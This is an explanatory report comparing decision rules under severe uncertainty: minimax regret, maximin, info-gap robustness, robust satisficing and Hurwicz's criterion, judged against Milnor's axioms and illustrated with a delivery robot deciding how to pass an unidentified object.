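Maximin training does not work as well, according to an appendix to the same paper, even though a mouse that ignores the cheese also earns little reward on the unusual levels. An adversary that looks for low rewards will choose levels on which no policy can do well, such as a maze with the cheese walled in. Every policy earns nothing there, so all policies have the same worst case, and training does not push the learner to improve on other levels.

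The team tested this by making the adversary look for low reward instead of high regret. In the corner game, for most training mixtures, about 80% of the levels it kept were unsolvable, compared with about 18% of ordinary levels. Mice trained this way performed badly even on ordinary levels. A regret-based adversary has no reason to keep a level where the cheese is walled in, because even the best possible reward is zero, so the regret is zero too. Maximin failed in the same way with the unavoidable van on the pavement.

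### When the largest regret cannot fall

A year earlier, Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024), in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*, identified a weakness in regret-based training. Some regret is irreducible because the agent lacks the information needed to avoid it. The adversary keeps choosing the levels with the highest regret, even when the agent has nothing more to learn from them.

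One simple example is a T-shaped maze with a goal at the end of one arm. The agent can't see which arm, and it gets a reward of 1 for the right choice and −1 for the wrong one. It can only guess, so its average reward is 0 and its regret is 1. The adversary can also offer ordinary mazes that the agent could learn to solve, but the reward for solving these is only 0.9, so their regret is never above 0.9. The adversary therefore keeps offering T-mazes, and the agent never learns to solve the others.

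The delivery robot could have the same problem. Suppose it trains on both unknown objects and clearly recognised ones, and always picks a single act. Its largest regret on the unknown objects can't go below 20. A policy that creeps past every recognised paper bag has a regret of 6 each time, which it could avoid by driving on. But 6 is below 20, so the policy still counts as a minimax-regret policy, and training against an adversary that looks only for the largest regret would never correct this behaviour.

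Beukman and colleagues demonstrated this in a game with 64 levers, of which one is correct. The agent earns 1 for the correct lever and −1 for any other, and both amounts are ten times as large when the answer is hidden. The agent can only guess when the answer is hidden, so its regret is about 19.7, compared with at most 2 when the answer is visible. Under standard regret training, the agent practised almost entirely on hidden answers and then failed to pull the correct lever even when the answer was visible.

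Their repair works in stages. It first finds a minimax-regret policy in the usual way. It then fixes the agent's behaviour in every situation that could arise on the levels the adversary has used, removes those levels, and minimises the largest regret on the rest. Each further round repeats this on the levels that remain. The team proved that this never increases either the original largest regret or the largest regret on the remaining levels. For the delivery robot, the first round would settle what to do about unknown objects, and a later one would train it to drive straight past recognised bags.

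In the lever game, an agent trained this way made no mistakes when the answer was visible and guessed no worse when it was hidden. The team also trained simulated walking robots and gave the adversary a second task with an unguessable answer. On the ordinary walking task, a four-legged robot scored 257 with the repair and −50 without it, and a two-legged walker scored 344 instead of 126.

The team designed these tests to contain irreducible regret, and noted that it had caused little trouble in many earlier benchmarks. One reason is that a single policy can often do well on every level. Another is that the usual regret estimates are too rough to make the adversary keep choosing levels where regret can't be reduced, so the problem may grow as the estimates improve. The repair also requires the trainer to know whether a series of observations could have come from a level used in an earlier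 round. That was easy to compute in these small games, but on a real pavement it would mean knowing everything that could have set off the unknown flag.

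## What does info-gap robustness add?

The rules so far give limited help to a designer who has an estimate but doesn't trust it. Expected utility treats the probabilities 0.96, 0.02 and 0.02 as exact, while maximin and minimax regret ignore them. Info-gap decision theory, developed by Yakov Ben-Haim, an engineer at the Technion in Israel, calculates for each act how wrong the estimate can be before the payoff might fall below an acceptable level. It picks the act that tolerates the most error.

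### An estimate, nested sets and a required payoff

An info-gap analysis, as Ben-Haim (2010) explains it, needs an estimate, a required payoff r and a family of nested sets that describe possible errors in the estimate. A number α, the horizon of uncertainty, fixes the size of each set. The set at α = 0 contains only the estimate, and each larger set contains all the smaller ones. The analysis assigns no probabilities within the sets and doesn't assume that anyone knows the true size of the error.

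For the delivery robot, let U(α) contain every set of probabilities that the designer can reach by moving at most α of probability between states. With α = 0.05, for example, it includes 0.91, 0.02 and 0.07, where all the error goes towards animals. Then

robustness(act, r) = the largest α for which the act's expected payoff is at least r everywhere in U(α)

The most harmful error moves probability from "harmless" to "animal". Each unit moved costs Continue 130 points, the gap between 30 and −100, and costs Creep past 44. Their worst expected payoffs are therefore 26.2 − 130α and 22.76 − 44α. Setting these equal to r gives

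- Continue: (26.2 − r) / 130
- Creep past: (22.76 − r) / 44

A negative result counts as zero. The formulas hold until the probability of "harmless" reaches zero, at α = 0.96. Stop always scores 0, so it tolerates any error if r is 0 or less and none if r is higher.

| Required payoff r | Continue | Creep past | Stop | Most robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 0.017 | 0 | 0 | Continue |
| 22 | 0.032 | 0.017 | 0 | Continue |
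| 21 | 0.040 | 0.040 | 0 | Tie |
| 10 | 0.125 | 0.290 | 0 | Creep past |
| 0 | 0.202 | 0.517 | No limit | Stop |

On a graph of robustness against r, the lines for continuing and creeping past cross at r = 21. The robot should continue if the designer requires more than 21 points per flag, creep past if she requires between 0 and 21, and stop if she requires 0 or less. At the crossing, an error of 0.04 raises the chance of an animal from 0.02 to 0.06, which is the break-even point found earlier.

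A more demanding requirement makes the robot take more risk. If the designer requires 24 points per flag, creeping past fails even when the estimate is right, so the robot drives on at full speed. But Continue has a robustness of only 0.017. If 4% of flags came from animals instead of the estimated 2%, it would average 23.6 points and miss the requirement. The designer should treat such low robustness as a reason to lower the requirement. If the requirement is above 26.2, no act meets it even if the estimate is right, and the rule can't choose between the acts.

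At the other end, a tiny change in r has a large effect. The robot stops if the designer requires nothing, but if she requires a tenth of a point, Stop has no robustness and Creep past tolerates an error of 0.515.

The theory also measures the potential for good surprises with opportuneness, the smallest error that would make a hoped-for payoff possible, so a lower figure is better. For a hoped-for average of 28, Continue needs an error of only 0.014 in the right direction, while Creep past can never average more than 24. In *Why Risk Analysis is Difficult, and Some Thoughts on How to Proceed* (2012), Ben-Haim suggests using opportuneness to break ties between equally robust acts, or giving up a little robustness for a much better chance of a windfall. For a robot that may be driving at an animal, using it to break ties is probably enough.

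### Planning a search from a doubtful map

Sisso, Shima and Ben-Haim, in *Info-Gap Approach to Multi Agent Search Under Severe Uncertainty* (2010), tried the method on simulated drones that search separate patches of land for a stationary target. The planner has limited fuel and a map showing the estimated probability that the target is in each patch. If a drone spends time τ in the right patch, it finds the target with probability 1 − e^(−aτ), where a depends on its speed, its sensor and the size of the patch.

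In the simplest case, one drone searches two patches, which are estimated to hold the target with probabilities of 0.65 and 0.35. If these estimates are right, the best division of time finds the target with a probability of about 0.73, compared with about 0.63 for staying in the likelier patch. But suppose each estimate can be wrong by up to α. Errors in both estimates can then lower the chance of success for a drone that visits both patches, while only one error can do so for a drone that stays in one. Staying in one patch is therefore the more robust plan if the planner's minimum acceptable probability of success is below about 0.41.

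In a case with four patches, the estimated probabilities were 0.45, 0.05, 0.15 and 0.35, and the team limited the sum of the errors instead of the error in each patch. The expected-utility plan divided the search between the two most likely patches. The most robust plan for a required probability of 0.4 gave those two equal time and also spent some time in the third most likely. This lowered the expected chance of finding the target from 0.67 to 0.64, but raised robustness at a required probability of 0.2 from 0.55 to 0.63. The expected-utility plan was the more robust of the two only when the required probability was above about 0.53.

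Concentrating the search was more robust in the two-patch case, and spreading it out was more robust in the four-patch case, because the nested sets had different shapes. When the estimates for all patches can be wrong at once, each extra patch adds another possible error. When only the total error is limited, the worst error falls on whichever patch the plan relies on most, so relying on several patches helps. When the team limited the error in each of the four patches separately, the most robust plan for a requirement of 0.4 was the expected-utility plan. A planner with a vague map has to choose a shape for the errors, and in this case that choice determined whether the info-gap analysis changed the plan.

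The team also generated 500 random scenarios with three drones and 15 patches. For a required probability of 0.5, the robust plans tolerated 5.3% more error on average than the expected-utility plans and lost only 0.4% of expected utility on average. In 14% of the scenarios, the plan meant to be robust tolerated less error than the expected-utility plan, because the search algorithm doesn't always find the best plan.

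The team scored the plans with the same nested sets it had used to choose them, and did not test how many targets the drones found when given wrong maps. The results therefore show that the robust plans tolerate more error of the assumed kind, but not that they would find more targets in practice.

Plans chosen for very low requirements gave up a lot of expected utility for little extra robustness. In one 15-patch scenario, the plan for a requirement of 0.1 was only 1% more robust at that level than the plan for 0.5, which had about 50% higher expected utility. Sisso and colleagues find it hard to imagine anyone choosing the first plan, even if 0.1 really is the line between success and failure. The delivery robot has a similar problem at r = 0. It stops, which guarantees a payoff of 0 but gives up an expected 22.76 points per flag, although Creep past would also meet the requirement unless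 more than half of the probability were misplaced. A designer who values anything above the requirement should look at the whole curve before choosing r.

### Is it maximin under another name?

In his book, Ben-Haim describes info-gap theory as "radically different from all current theories of decision under uncertainty". Moshe Sniedovich, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne, has disputed this since 2006. In *The Art and Science of Modeling Decision-Making Under Severe Uncertainty* (2007), he proved that info-gap's robustness rule is a special case of maximin.

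In his construction, the agent chooses an act and a horizon α together. An imagined opponent then picks the worst probabilities in U(α). The agent scores α if the act still meets the requirement and 0 if it doesn't. For r = 10, creeping past with α = 0.29 scores 0.29, creeping past with α = 0.30 scores 0, and continuing with α = 0.12 scores 0.12. The act and horizon with the highest worst-case score are therefore the most robust act and its robustness.

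Ben-Haim replied that the two rules can choose differently from the same information. He means a maximin that fixes the horizon in advance. Suppose the robot's designer believes that up to 0.1 of the probability may be in the wrong place. The worst expected payoffs are then 13.2 for Continue, 18.36 for Creep past and 0 for Stop, so maximin selects Creep past. If she requires 22 points, however, info-gap selects Continue, which guarantees them for errors up to 0.032, compared with 0.017 for Creep past. Neither act can guarantee 22 points if the error may be as large as 0.1.

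In *Anatomy of a Misguided Maximin/Minimax Formulation of Info-Gap's Robustness Model* (2008), Sniedovich answers that maximin doesn't require a fixed horizon. He objects that the argument draws a conclusion about all maximin models after considering only some of them. In *When is Non-Probabilistic Robustness a Good Probabilistic Bet?* (2011), Ben-Haim accepts that an observer can always describe an info-gap choice as a maximin choice by supposing a suitable horizon. He maintains that the rules still differ for the person deciding, who may know what result she needs without knowing how large the errors could be.

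Sniedovich is right about the mathematics, and Ben-Haim is right that the designer has to supply different information. The mathematical point matters in practice because the info-gap rule shares some of maximin's faults. Suppose the designer adds the van from the earlier example, with payoffs of −500, −501 and −502, and estimates its probability at zero. The worst error now moves probability from "harmless" to "van". Each unit of probability moved lowers the expected payoff of Continue by 530 points, Creep past by 525 and Stop by 502. Continue still meets a required payoff of 0 with an error of up to 0.049, Creep past with up to 0.043, and Stop only with no error. The robot therefore drives on at full speed because of a van that it can't avoid and that nobody expects.

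The zero point also affects robustness. If the designer measures every payoff relative to Continue, then Continue scores 0 in every state and meets a required payoff r of 0 however wrong the estimate is. She can't correct for this by adjusting r, because each column has shifted by a different amount.

The designer can deal with the van by letting errors grow at different rates, for example by allowing only a thousandth of α to move to "van". The drone model has weights that let a planner allow smaller errors where the information is better. But a weight of a thousandth for the van is again a judgement about probability. Hayes, Barry and colleagues object to this kind of repair in *Severe uncertainty and info-gap decision theory* (2013). They call such appeals to plausibility "ad hoc" and incompatible with the theory's core premise, in a passage reproduced in *Info-gap decision theory and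 the small applied world of environmental decision-making* (2013). A robot's designer may not care about that premise, but she should at least record the weights as beliefs about what is likely.

### Searching around a guess

Sniedovich's other main objection is that info-gap analysis starts from the estimate and stops at the first error large enough to cause a failure, even though the theory is meant for severe uncertainty, in which the estimate may be little better than a guess. Sniedovich proved that an act's robustness therefore doesn't depend on how much further the real possibilities extend.

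Sniedovich illustrates this with an investor who divides money between two assets and requires a return of 10. If the estimated values are 16 and 14, the most robust division puts 60% into the first asset and meets the requirement for all values within a circle of radius 7.2 around the estimate. If the estimates are 20 and 20, the most robust division is 50% in each, with a radius of 14.1. As the estimates move from 10 and 20 to 20 and 10, the best share in the first asset rises from 0% to 100%. He asks why an investor who knows almost nothing should prefer the answer from one estimate to that from another.

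The example exaggerates the danger in one respect, because the 60% division is also nearly the most robust one around estimates of 20 and 20, with a radius of 13.9. Small changes in the estimate may not matter much, but large ones can reverse the whole investment.

In *A bird's view of info-gap decision theory* (2010), Sniedovich points out that info-gap's robustness measure is equivalent to the "radius of stability", an established measure of how much disturbance a system can take before it becomes unstable. He considers the measure useful for small disturbances around a reliable value but not for severe uncertainty. Some researchers outside the dispute agree. McPhail and colleagues (2018) excluded info-gap measures from their comparison of robustness measures because these measures "only assess robustness locally" (quoted in Sniedovich, *Review 3-2022*, 2022).

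Ben-Haim answers that the nested sets keep growing, usually without limit, so the analysis isn't confined to a fixed neighbourhood. In his 2012 reply to Sniedovich's *Fooled by Local Robustness* (2012), he adds that the analyst's confidence in an act should depend on how much error it tolerates. She can trust it over a wide range if it tolerates very large errors, but only near the estimate if it tolerates just small ones.

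This is a reasonable reply as long as the analyst can tell whether a given robustness is large. The investor can't easily do so, because the model lets an asset's value be any number. The robot's designer can judge more easily, because at most 0.98 of the probability can move towards "animal". At a required payoff of 0, Creep past tolerates an error of 0.517, over half of that range. She still can't determine from the analysis how likely an error of that size is.

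### When robustness tracks the chance of success

Ben-Haim's strongest argument is that the most robust act is sometimes also the one most likely to meet the requirement. When it is, an agent can maximise its probability of success without knowing that probability. He calls the results that establish this "proxy theorems", because robustness stands in for probability.

In the simplest case, from his 2012 article, the outcome of one option is certain. Choosing that option guarantees success if the outcome meets the requirement. Otherwise it guarantees failure, so any other option is at least as good. Stop is such an option for the robot. This explains why the robot should stop when r is 0 or less, if meeting the requirement is all that matters, but it doesn't help it choose between Continue and Creep past.

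The general theorem in Ben-Haim's 2011 paper covers cases where the uncertainty is about a single number and each act's result always improves, or always worsens, as that number rises. Robustness and the probability of success then rank two acts in the same order if and only if the nested sets are "coherent" with the true probability distribution. Roughly, this means that if one act's outcome is subject to larger errors than another's, the sets must reflect that. The sets are automatically coherent if neither they nor the distribution depends on the act.

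The robot's problem meets these conditions if the chance of debris is known to be 0.02 and only the chance of an animal, a, varies from street to street. If the required payoff is 10, Continue succeeds where a is at most 0.145, and Creep past succeeds where a is at most 0.31. Creep past therefore succeeds on every street where Continue does, so it is at least as likely to succeed whatever the distribution of a.

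If the chance of debris may vary too, there are two uncertain numbers and the theorem no longer applies directly, but the same reasoning works for almost every requirement. If r is below about 20.9, any mixture of objects that lets Continue meet the requirement also lets Creep past meet it. If r is above about 21.4, any mixture that lets Creep past meet the requirement also lets Continue meet it. The more robust of the two acts can be less likely to succeed only when r is between these values.

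An act succeeds here if its average payoff over many flags reaches r. This criterion doesn't measure how far a failing act falls short or guarantee that a single encounter will go well. Someone who cares about the one animal in front of the robot may want a different requirement, such as a limit on the chance of hitting it.

Other problems may not have such convenient payoffs. Ben-Haim acknowledges that proxy theorems need strict conditions, and an agent can't directly check whether its sets are coherent with a distribution it doesn't know. He replies that agents whose sets happen to be coherent will survive more often. Competition may therefore select for them, as it might among foraging animals, but a robot that meets a new kind of object hasn't been through any such selection.

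In *Uncertainty, Probability and Robust Preferences* (2011), Ben-Haim asks whether preferring the more robust act depends on a hidden assumption about probabilities. Treating all the possibilities as equally likely could justify the preference, but so could infinitely many other distributions, so the agent needn't believe in any particular one. He also argues that an agent with no probabilistic beliefs should still prefer the more robust act, because it has to decide somehow. He calls this last argument pragmatic, not a logical proof. The need to decide is a good reason to have some rule, but it isn't a reason to choose info-gap over maximin or minimax regret, which also work without probabilities.

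### When the classifier never saw the category

How much the robot's designer should worry about the estimate's quality depends on its source. Suppose it came from checked flags, the chance of debris is settled, and she requires 20 points. Continue then meets the requirement if the error in the chance of an animal is at most 0.048, and Creep past meets it if the error is at most 0.063. With 100 checked flags, the upper limit for animals was about 7%, an error of 0.05, so Creep past would still meet the requirement and Continue would just miss it. With 1,000 flags, the limit was about 3%, and both would meet it. This is a good use of info-gap analysis, although the designer needs ordinary statistics to judge whether the tolerated error is large enough.

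An estimate taken from the classifier's own confidence is much worse. Narasimhan and colleagues showed that a classifier can give the same output whether the chance of an unseen category is 1% or 97%. Sniedovich's objection succeeds here, because the error could cover almost the whole range and a tolerance of 0.29 offers little reassurance.

This objection is weaker against the ranking of Continue and Creep past. At a required payoff r of 10, Creep past meets the requirement for every mixture of objects for which Continue does. Continue can therefore never be the more robust of the two, even if the designer's estimate is a wild guess. Their curves cross at an r between about 20.9 and 21.4 for any estimate under which both acts can meet the requirement, so the choice of r matters far more here than the estimate.

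The robot's payoffs make this possible because both moving acts do best with harmless objects and worst with animals. Suppose the robot can also fetch help, with the earlier payoffs of −60 for a harmless object, 0 for debris and 15 for an animal. With a required payoff of 10, fetching help has no robustness if the estimate is mostly "harmless", but it is the most robust act if the estimate is nearly all "animal". A bad estimate could then easily lead to the wrong act.

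A designer can test the result by supposing that every flag is a genuinely new object. Under the earlier base rates, the probabilities would then be 0.56, 0.22 and 0.22, a shift of 0.40 from the original estimate. If the required payoff is 5, Creep past meets it for any error up to 0.404, just enough to cover this case, while Continue meets it only up to 0.163. If the required payoff is 10, Creep past is no longer guaranteed to meet it, although it would average 10.4 in this case. Robustness allows for the worst error of a given size, and the actual error may be less harmful.

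The nested sets contain only the states on the designer's list, so they leave out an open drain that nobody thought of. The guarantee can still hold if each act does at least as well with the unlisted thing as in its worst listed state. The drain's earlier payoffs (−80, −10 and 0) are no worse than those for an animal, so adding it to the table with a probability of zero changes no act's robustness. But if creeping over some unforeseen object had a payoff of −60, the tolerance of Creep past at r = 10 would fall from 0.29 to 0.15. As with expected utility, the designer needs a limit on how bad a surprise could be.

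### Limiting the shortfall

Info-gap robustness doesn't take account of what happens once an act has failed. Just beyond its limit, an act might miss the requirement by a point or by a hundred. A related approach called robust satisficing, which goes back to work by Brown and Sim in 2009, controls the shortfall at every size of error. It picks the act with the smallest number k for which

target − payoff ≤ k × size of the error

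holds for every possible error. The number k measures fragility, the largest shortfall per unit of error.

In the robot's table, we can measure the size of the error by the amount of probability moved. With a target of 10, k is about 31 for Creep past and 113 for Continue. Stop doesn't qualify, because it misses the target even with no error. With a target of 22, k is about 43 for Creep past and 126 for Continue, so robust satisficing chooses Creep past where info-gap chose Continue. Creep past remains the choice for any target above 0 and up to 22.76, its expected payoff under the estimate.

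This rule suits a designer who cares how badly things go when the estimate is wrong. But in these calculations, the extreme case where almost every object is an animal determines k, so the rule is more cautious than info-gap at demanding targets and more sensitive to one far-fetched scenario.

Both approaches need a way to judge which errors are large. Zhao, Jiang and Qi (2026), in *Conformal Robustness in Prediction-Driven Decision-Making*, judge this from a predictor's past errors. They keep the predictor fixed, run it on cases it wasn't trained on, and score each case by how far the prediction was from the truth. With 99 such cases, the next case's score will be no higher than the 95th-smallest score at least 95% of the time. This technique, conformal prediction, works with any predictor, even an opaque one.

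The new method, conformal robust satisficing, uses the same score to measure the size of the error in the formula for k, so the result misses the target by no more than k times the threshold at least 95% of the time. For example, a grocer with a demand forecast can set a limit on costs and look for the stocking plan that is least fragile with respect to that limit.

Zhao and colleagues also analyse a method that starts from a reliability level, such as 95%, and plans for the worst case within that level. If the uncertainty affects only the objective and some standard mathematical conditions hold, the two methods produce the same family of decisions, and each reliability level corresponds to a target. Maximin with a fixed horizon and info-gap are related in much the same way. The decision maker can therefore set either the reliability level or the target, whichever she finds easier to justify.

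In a benchmark where a planner had to choose items for a knapsack, the framework achieved 23.2% to 97.7% more utility than two other robust methods, and did almost as well as trusting the forecast. In inventory planning with real data from an online grocer, it improved reliability and reduced costs.

These guarantees require the new case to be exchangeable with the calibration cases, meaning that their order carries no information. That condition fails if a robot's past errors were on bins and bicycles and it has started to encounter a new kind of object. Even when the condition holds, the 95% is an average over all cases. If one object in a hundred is new, the method could fail on every new object and still meet the 95% guarantee. Zhao and colleagues note that nobody can guarantee coverage for each situation separately without further assumptions.

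Calibrating only on checked "unknown" flags would be better, because it would exclude the familiar objects that the robot recognises easily. But in the earlier calculation, only about 9% of the flags came from new objects, so a 90% guarantee over all flags could still fail for every new object. To get a guarantee for new objects, the designer would need a separate calibration record of them, and future new objects would have to resemble those in the record.

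## Can one rule meet every reasonable requirement?

Every rule so far that works without probabilities depends on something that seems irrelevant. Equal weighting depends on how finely the designer divides the states, maximin on where she sets the zero in each column, and minimax regret on acts that the robot never chooses. John Milnor's work shows that no rule of this kind avoids all three faults.

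*Games Against Nature* (Milnor, 1951) lists requirements, or axioms, that a reasonable rule might meet and compares the standard rules with them. The axioms take their names from the payoff table, where rows are acts and columns are states. Milnor wrote the paper as a RAND Corporation memorandum, but it is usually cited in the version printed in 1954.

| Axiom | What it requires | Equal weighting | Maximin | Minimax regret |
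|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering | The rule ranks all the acts, with ties allowed and no cycles. | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Symmetry | The names and order of the acts and states make no difference. | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Strong domination | An act that pays more than another in every state ranks above it. | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Continuity | A ranking that holds as payoffs approach certain values doesn't reverse when they get there. | Yes | Yes | Yes |
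| Linearity | Multiplying all payoffs by one positive number, or adding one number to all of them, changes nothing. | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Row adjunction | Adding a new act doesn't change the ranking of the old ones. | Yes | Yes | **No** |
| Column linearity | Adding one number to every act's payoff in a single state changes nothing. | Yes | **No** | Yes |
| Column duplication | Adding an exact copy of a state changes nothing. | **No** | Yes | Yes |
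| Convexity | If two acts are equally good, an act that pays their average in every state is at least as good. | Yes | Yes | Yes |

(A tenth axiom is the weaker form of row adjunction mentioned earlier, which minimax regret satisfies.)

Each rule breaks exactly one of the nine axioms. Cordone's *Decision-making under ignorance* (2024) compares six rules with a similar list of seven properties, and again each breaks one. Milnor also proved which axioms single out each rule. Maskin's *Decision-Making Under Ignorance with Implications for Social Choice* (1979) restates one of these results: equal weighting is the only rule that satisfies ordering, symmetry, strong domination, row adjunction and column linearity together. Since equal weighting breaks column duplication, no rule can satisfy all nine axioms.

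### A bonus the robot cannot affect

Suppose a wildlife charity pays the robot's operator whenever a flagged object turns out to be an animal, whatever the robot did. If the payment is worth 120 points, every payoff in the "animal" column rises by 120.

| Act | Harmless | Debris | Animal | Worst payoff | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 30 | −30 | 20 | −30 | 100 |
| Creep past | 24 | 6 | 100 | 6 | 20 |
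| Stop | 0 | 0 | 120 | 0 | 30 |

The differences between the acts are the same as before. For example, creeping past an animal is still 20 points worse than stopping for it. But maximin now picks Creep past instead of Stop, as it would with any bonus above 20 points. Minimax regret still picks Creep past because the regrets haven't changed. With the estimate of 0.96, 0.02 and 0.02, each act's expected utility rises by 2.4, so Continue still has the highest.

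A defender of maximin could say that the switch makes sense because the rule is meant to guarantee a result, and creeping past now guarantees 6 points while stopping guarantees none. This is a fair answer for a firm that will go bankrupt if its balance falls too low, but a poor one for the robot, because the charity's money does nothing for the animal.

Maskin proposes a related requirement, that adding a state in which all acts do equally well should change nothing. Maximin fails this too. If the added state were one in which a van crushed the robot whatever the robot did, for a payoff of −500, all three acts would have the same worst payoff and maximin couldn't choose between them. Minimax regret and equal weighting would still rank the acts as before.

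Puppe and Schlag (2006), in *Choice under Complete Uncertainty when Outcome Spaces are State Dependent*, found a gap in Milnor's case for maximin. His proof relies on symmetry, which requires swapping payoffs between states. That swap is impossible if payoffs in the van state can only be around −500 and those in every other state range from −100 to 30. A rule that ignores the van state and applies maximin to the others then satisfies all the axioms that normally single out maximin. The designer may therefore ignore the van state without giving up those axioms, but only because none of its possible payoffs could occur in the other states.

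### Why the axioms conflict

Some simple bets show the conflict. A bet on a state earns 1 point if that state holds and nothing otherwise. If there are only two states, "harmless" and "harmful", then by symmetry a bet on either is equally good.

We now split "harmful" into "debris" and "animal". The two new states are copies of each other for these two bets, so by column duplication a bet on "harmless" is still as good as a bet that pays for either debris or an animal. By the same reasoning, starting from "debris" and "not debris", a bet on debris is as good as a bet that pays for either a harmless object or an animal. But by symmetry, a bet on debris is also as good as a bet on "harmless". Ordering and row adjunction let us combine these comparisons, so a bet on "harmless" is as good as a bet on "harmless or animal", which means the extra point for an animal adds no value.

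Both of those last bets pay 1 point if the object is harmless. Column linearity lets the designer subtract that point from both, so a bet on "animal" is as good as no bet. The same argument applies to bets on the other two states. Adding the three bets one at a time, she concludes that a guaranteed point is no better than nothing, which contradicts strong domination.

Each rule breaks the argument at a different step. Equal weighting conflicts with the step that splits "harmful" in two. Minimax regret conflicts with the step that links comparisons made with different menus. Maximin is consistent with the argument until the last bet is added, because the worst payoff doesn't rise above zero until then.

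Gustafsson (2022), in *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature*, derives a contradiction from the first half alone. He requires an act to rank above any act that it dominates, even if it scores higher in only one state. "Harmless or animal" dominates "harmless", so the two can't be equally good. Maximin and minimax regret both violate this requirement because they can rank an act as equal to one it dominates. For example, if the robot could creep past with a raised axle and score 10 on debris instead of 6, both rules would rank the two ways of creeping as equal. A designer can discard dominated acts first, but Gustafsson's theorem implies that the combined procedure breaks one of his other conditions.

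### Only the best and worst cases

The economists Kenneth Arrow and Leonid Hurwicz accepted the conclusion that Gustafsson treats as absurd. In *An optimality criterion for decision-making under ignorance* (1977), they described complete ignorance as having no prior information that distinguishes any state from the others, and they did not assume a fixed list of states. They proved that a rule satisfying ordering, row adjunction, symmetry, column duplication and a weak form of dominance can depend only on each act's best and worst payoffs.

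The best-known rule of this kind is one that Hurwicz proposed in 1951. The agent chooses a weight α between 0 and 1, which measures its optimism, and picks the act with the highest value of

α × best payoff + (1 − α) × worst payoff

When α = 0, this rule is maximin. In the robot's original table, Continue scores 130α − 100, Creep past scores 44α − 20 and Stop scores 0. The robot stops if α is below about 0.45, creeps past if α is between about 0.45 and 0.93, and continues at full speed if α is higher.

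Hurwicz's rule breaks column linearity. With the charity's bonus, the robot creeps past if α is below about 0.23 and stops if α is above that. A more optimistic robot is now more inclined to stop, because it gives more weight to the possible 120 points. The rule also breaks convexity whenever α is above zero. Bets on "harmless" and on "debris" each score α, but an act that yields half a point in both of those states scores only α/2.

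In the original table, without the bonus, Creep past's payoff for debris could be anything from −20 to 24 without changing what the robot does. Denœux (2018), in *Decision-Making with Belief Functions*, considers Arrow and Hurwicz's theorem a strong argument for the rule, but *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) treats the theorem as a case of axioms that look harmless but cause trouble in combination.

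Two approaches let the middle payoffs count. *A Generalised Hurwicz Criterion* (2020) sorts each act's payoffs from worst to best and gives every position a weight. If all the weights are positive, the rule respects ordinary dominance, but copying a state changes the number of positions and can change the choice. Jaffray and Cohen (1980), in *Rational Behavior under Complete Ignorance*, instead allow an agent to be indifferent between A and B, and between B and C, but not between A and C. Their criteria depend mainly on the extreme payoffs, and other effects are second-order.

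### Info-gap and the axioms

Milnor's study is decades older than info-gap theory, so the comparison here is this report's own calculation from the info-gap rule's definition, not a published result. The calculation holds the estimate and the required payoff r fixed and, as before, lets errors move up to a given amount of probability between states.

Info-gap robustness satisfies ordering because it gives each act a single number. It satisfies row adjunction because that number depends only on the act's own payoffs. It also satisfies convexity, because if two acts both meet the requirement for every error up to some size, so does their average.

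It also satisfies column duplication if the designer limits the total probability moved and divides a state's estimate among its copies. If she instead allows each state's probability to be wrong by the same amount, as in one version of the drone search, the axiom can fail. When "harmless" is split into twenty kinds, each kind can lose some probability, so more can move in total.

The other five axioms fail:

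- **Symmetry** fails because the estimate treats the states differently.
- **Strong domination** fails when r is 10, because stopping and reversing into a hedge (−5 in every state) both have zero robustness, although stopping is better in every state.
- **Continuity** fails when r is 0. If Stop's payoff were a tiny amount below zero, Creep past would be more robust, but at exactly zero, Stop tolerates any error.
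- **Linearity** fails when r is 22, because doubling every payoff moves the robot from Continue to Creep past.
- **Column linearity** fails when r is 0. Stop was the only act that tolerated any error, but with the charity's bonus, Creep past can never average less than 6 and so ties with it.

Some of these failures are mild, although together they look like the worst record of all. Rescaling r along with the payoffs restores linearity, and discarding dominated acts first deals with the hedge. The failure of symmetry is deliberate, since a designer with an estimate isn't completely ignorant. The breaches of continuity and column linearity are more serious, because they leave the choice sensitive to small changes in r and to money the robot can't affect.

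### Which failures matter for an unknown object

TU Delft's lecture slides *Games Against Nature* (2010) rate row adjunction particularly important for their field, column linearity less important and column duplication not important at all, and therefore favour equal weighting. But *On the Foundations of Decision Theory* (Binmore, 2017) argues that axioms have to suit the environment in which people use them, just as Euclid's geometry works on a small field but not on the whole globe. For a robot facing an unidentified object, there is a good case for ranking these axioms in nearly the opposite order.

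Column duplication matters a lot here because the list of states depends on how the designer names things, and equal weighting gave a different answer when the designer listed more kinds of animal. Gustafsson replies that every plausible rule depends on how someone divides the states, so equal weighting is no worse than its rivals. He suggests treating two states as different only if some possible act, available or not, has different outcomes in them. Suppose the robot gets a horn that scares off pigeons but not tortoises. If only available acts counted, the horn would split "animal" into two states, and equal weighting would switch from Creep past to Stop even if the robot never used the horn. But Gustafsson admits that counting every possible act would probably produce an enormous number of states.

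The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz raises a further objection in *Gustafsson on decision-making under ignorance*. He imagines someone who has seen 1,000 ravens, all black, and must bet on the colour of the next one. There are more ways for a raven to be some other colour than to be black, so equal weighting over finely divided states favours betting against black. In the same way, a robot could have 1,000 harmless flags on record and still expect danger because an object can be dangerous in many ways.

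Row adjunction matters less if the robot has three acts that its designer fixed in advance, but the axiom still guards against cycles, which can arise even with so few acts. Anderson and Zachary show that minimax regret can produce a cycle when used to compare acts in pairs. For example, let A pay 0, 1 and 3 in three states, B pay 3, 0 and 1, and C pay 1, 3 and 0. Then B beats A, C beats B, and A beats C. The designer can avoid the cycle by having the robot compare all its acts at once, and she should recheck the result whenever an update adds an act.

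Column linearity falls between the two. It matters when payoffs include things the robot can't influence, when nobody can say how a zero in one state compares with a zero in another, as in Lavaland, or when the designer doubts whether a state belongs on the list. Dominitz and Manski multiply each state's payoffs or regrets by its degree of membership, and find that expected utility and minimax regret keep the properties they consider reasonable, while maximin loses two of them. Zero membership turns every payoff in a state into 0, which may then be an action's worst payoff. In the table with the charity's bonus, giving "harmless" zero membership makes Creep past and Stop tie at 0 under maximin, whereas deleting the column would leave Creep past ahead by 6 to 0. Minimax regret avoids this problem because no regret is lower than 0.

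A designer who has no probabilities therefore has reason to prefer minimax regret, because its fault is the easiest to control when the menu is short and fixed. However, the column duplication axiom covers only copies of states already on the list, and none of the nine axioms covers a state that nobody thought of.

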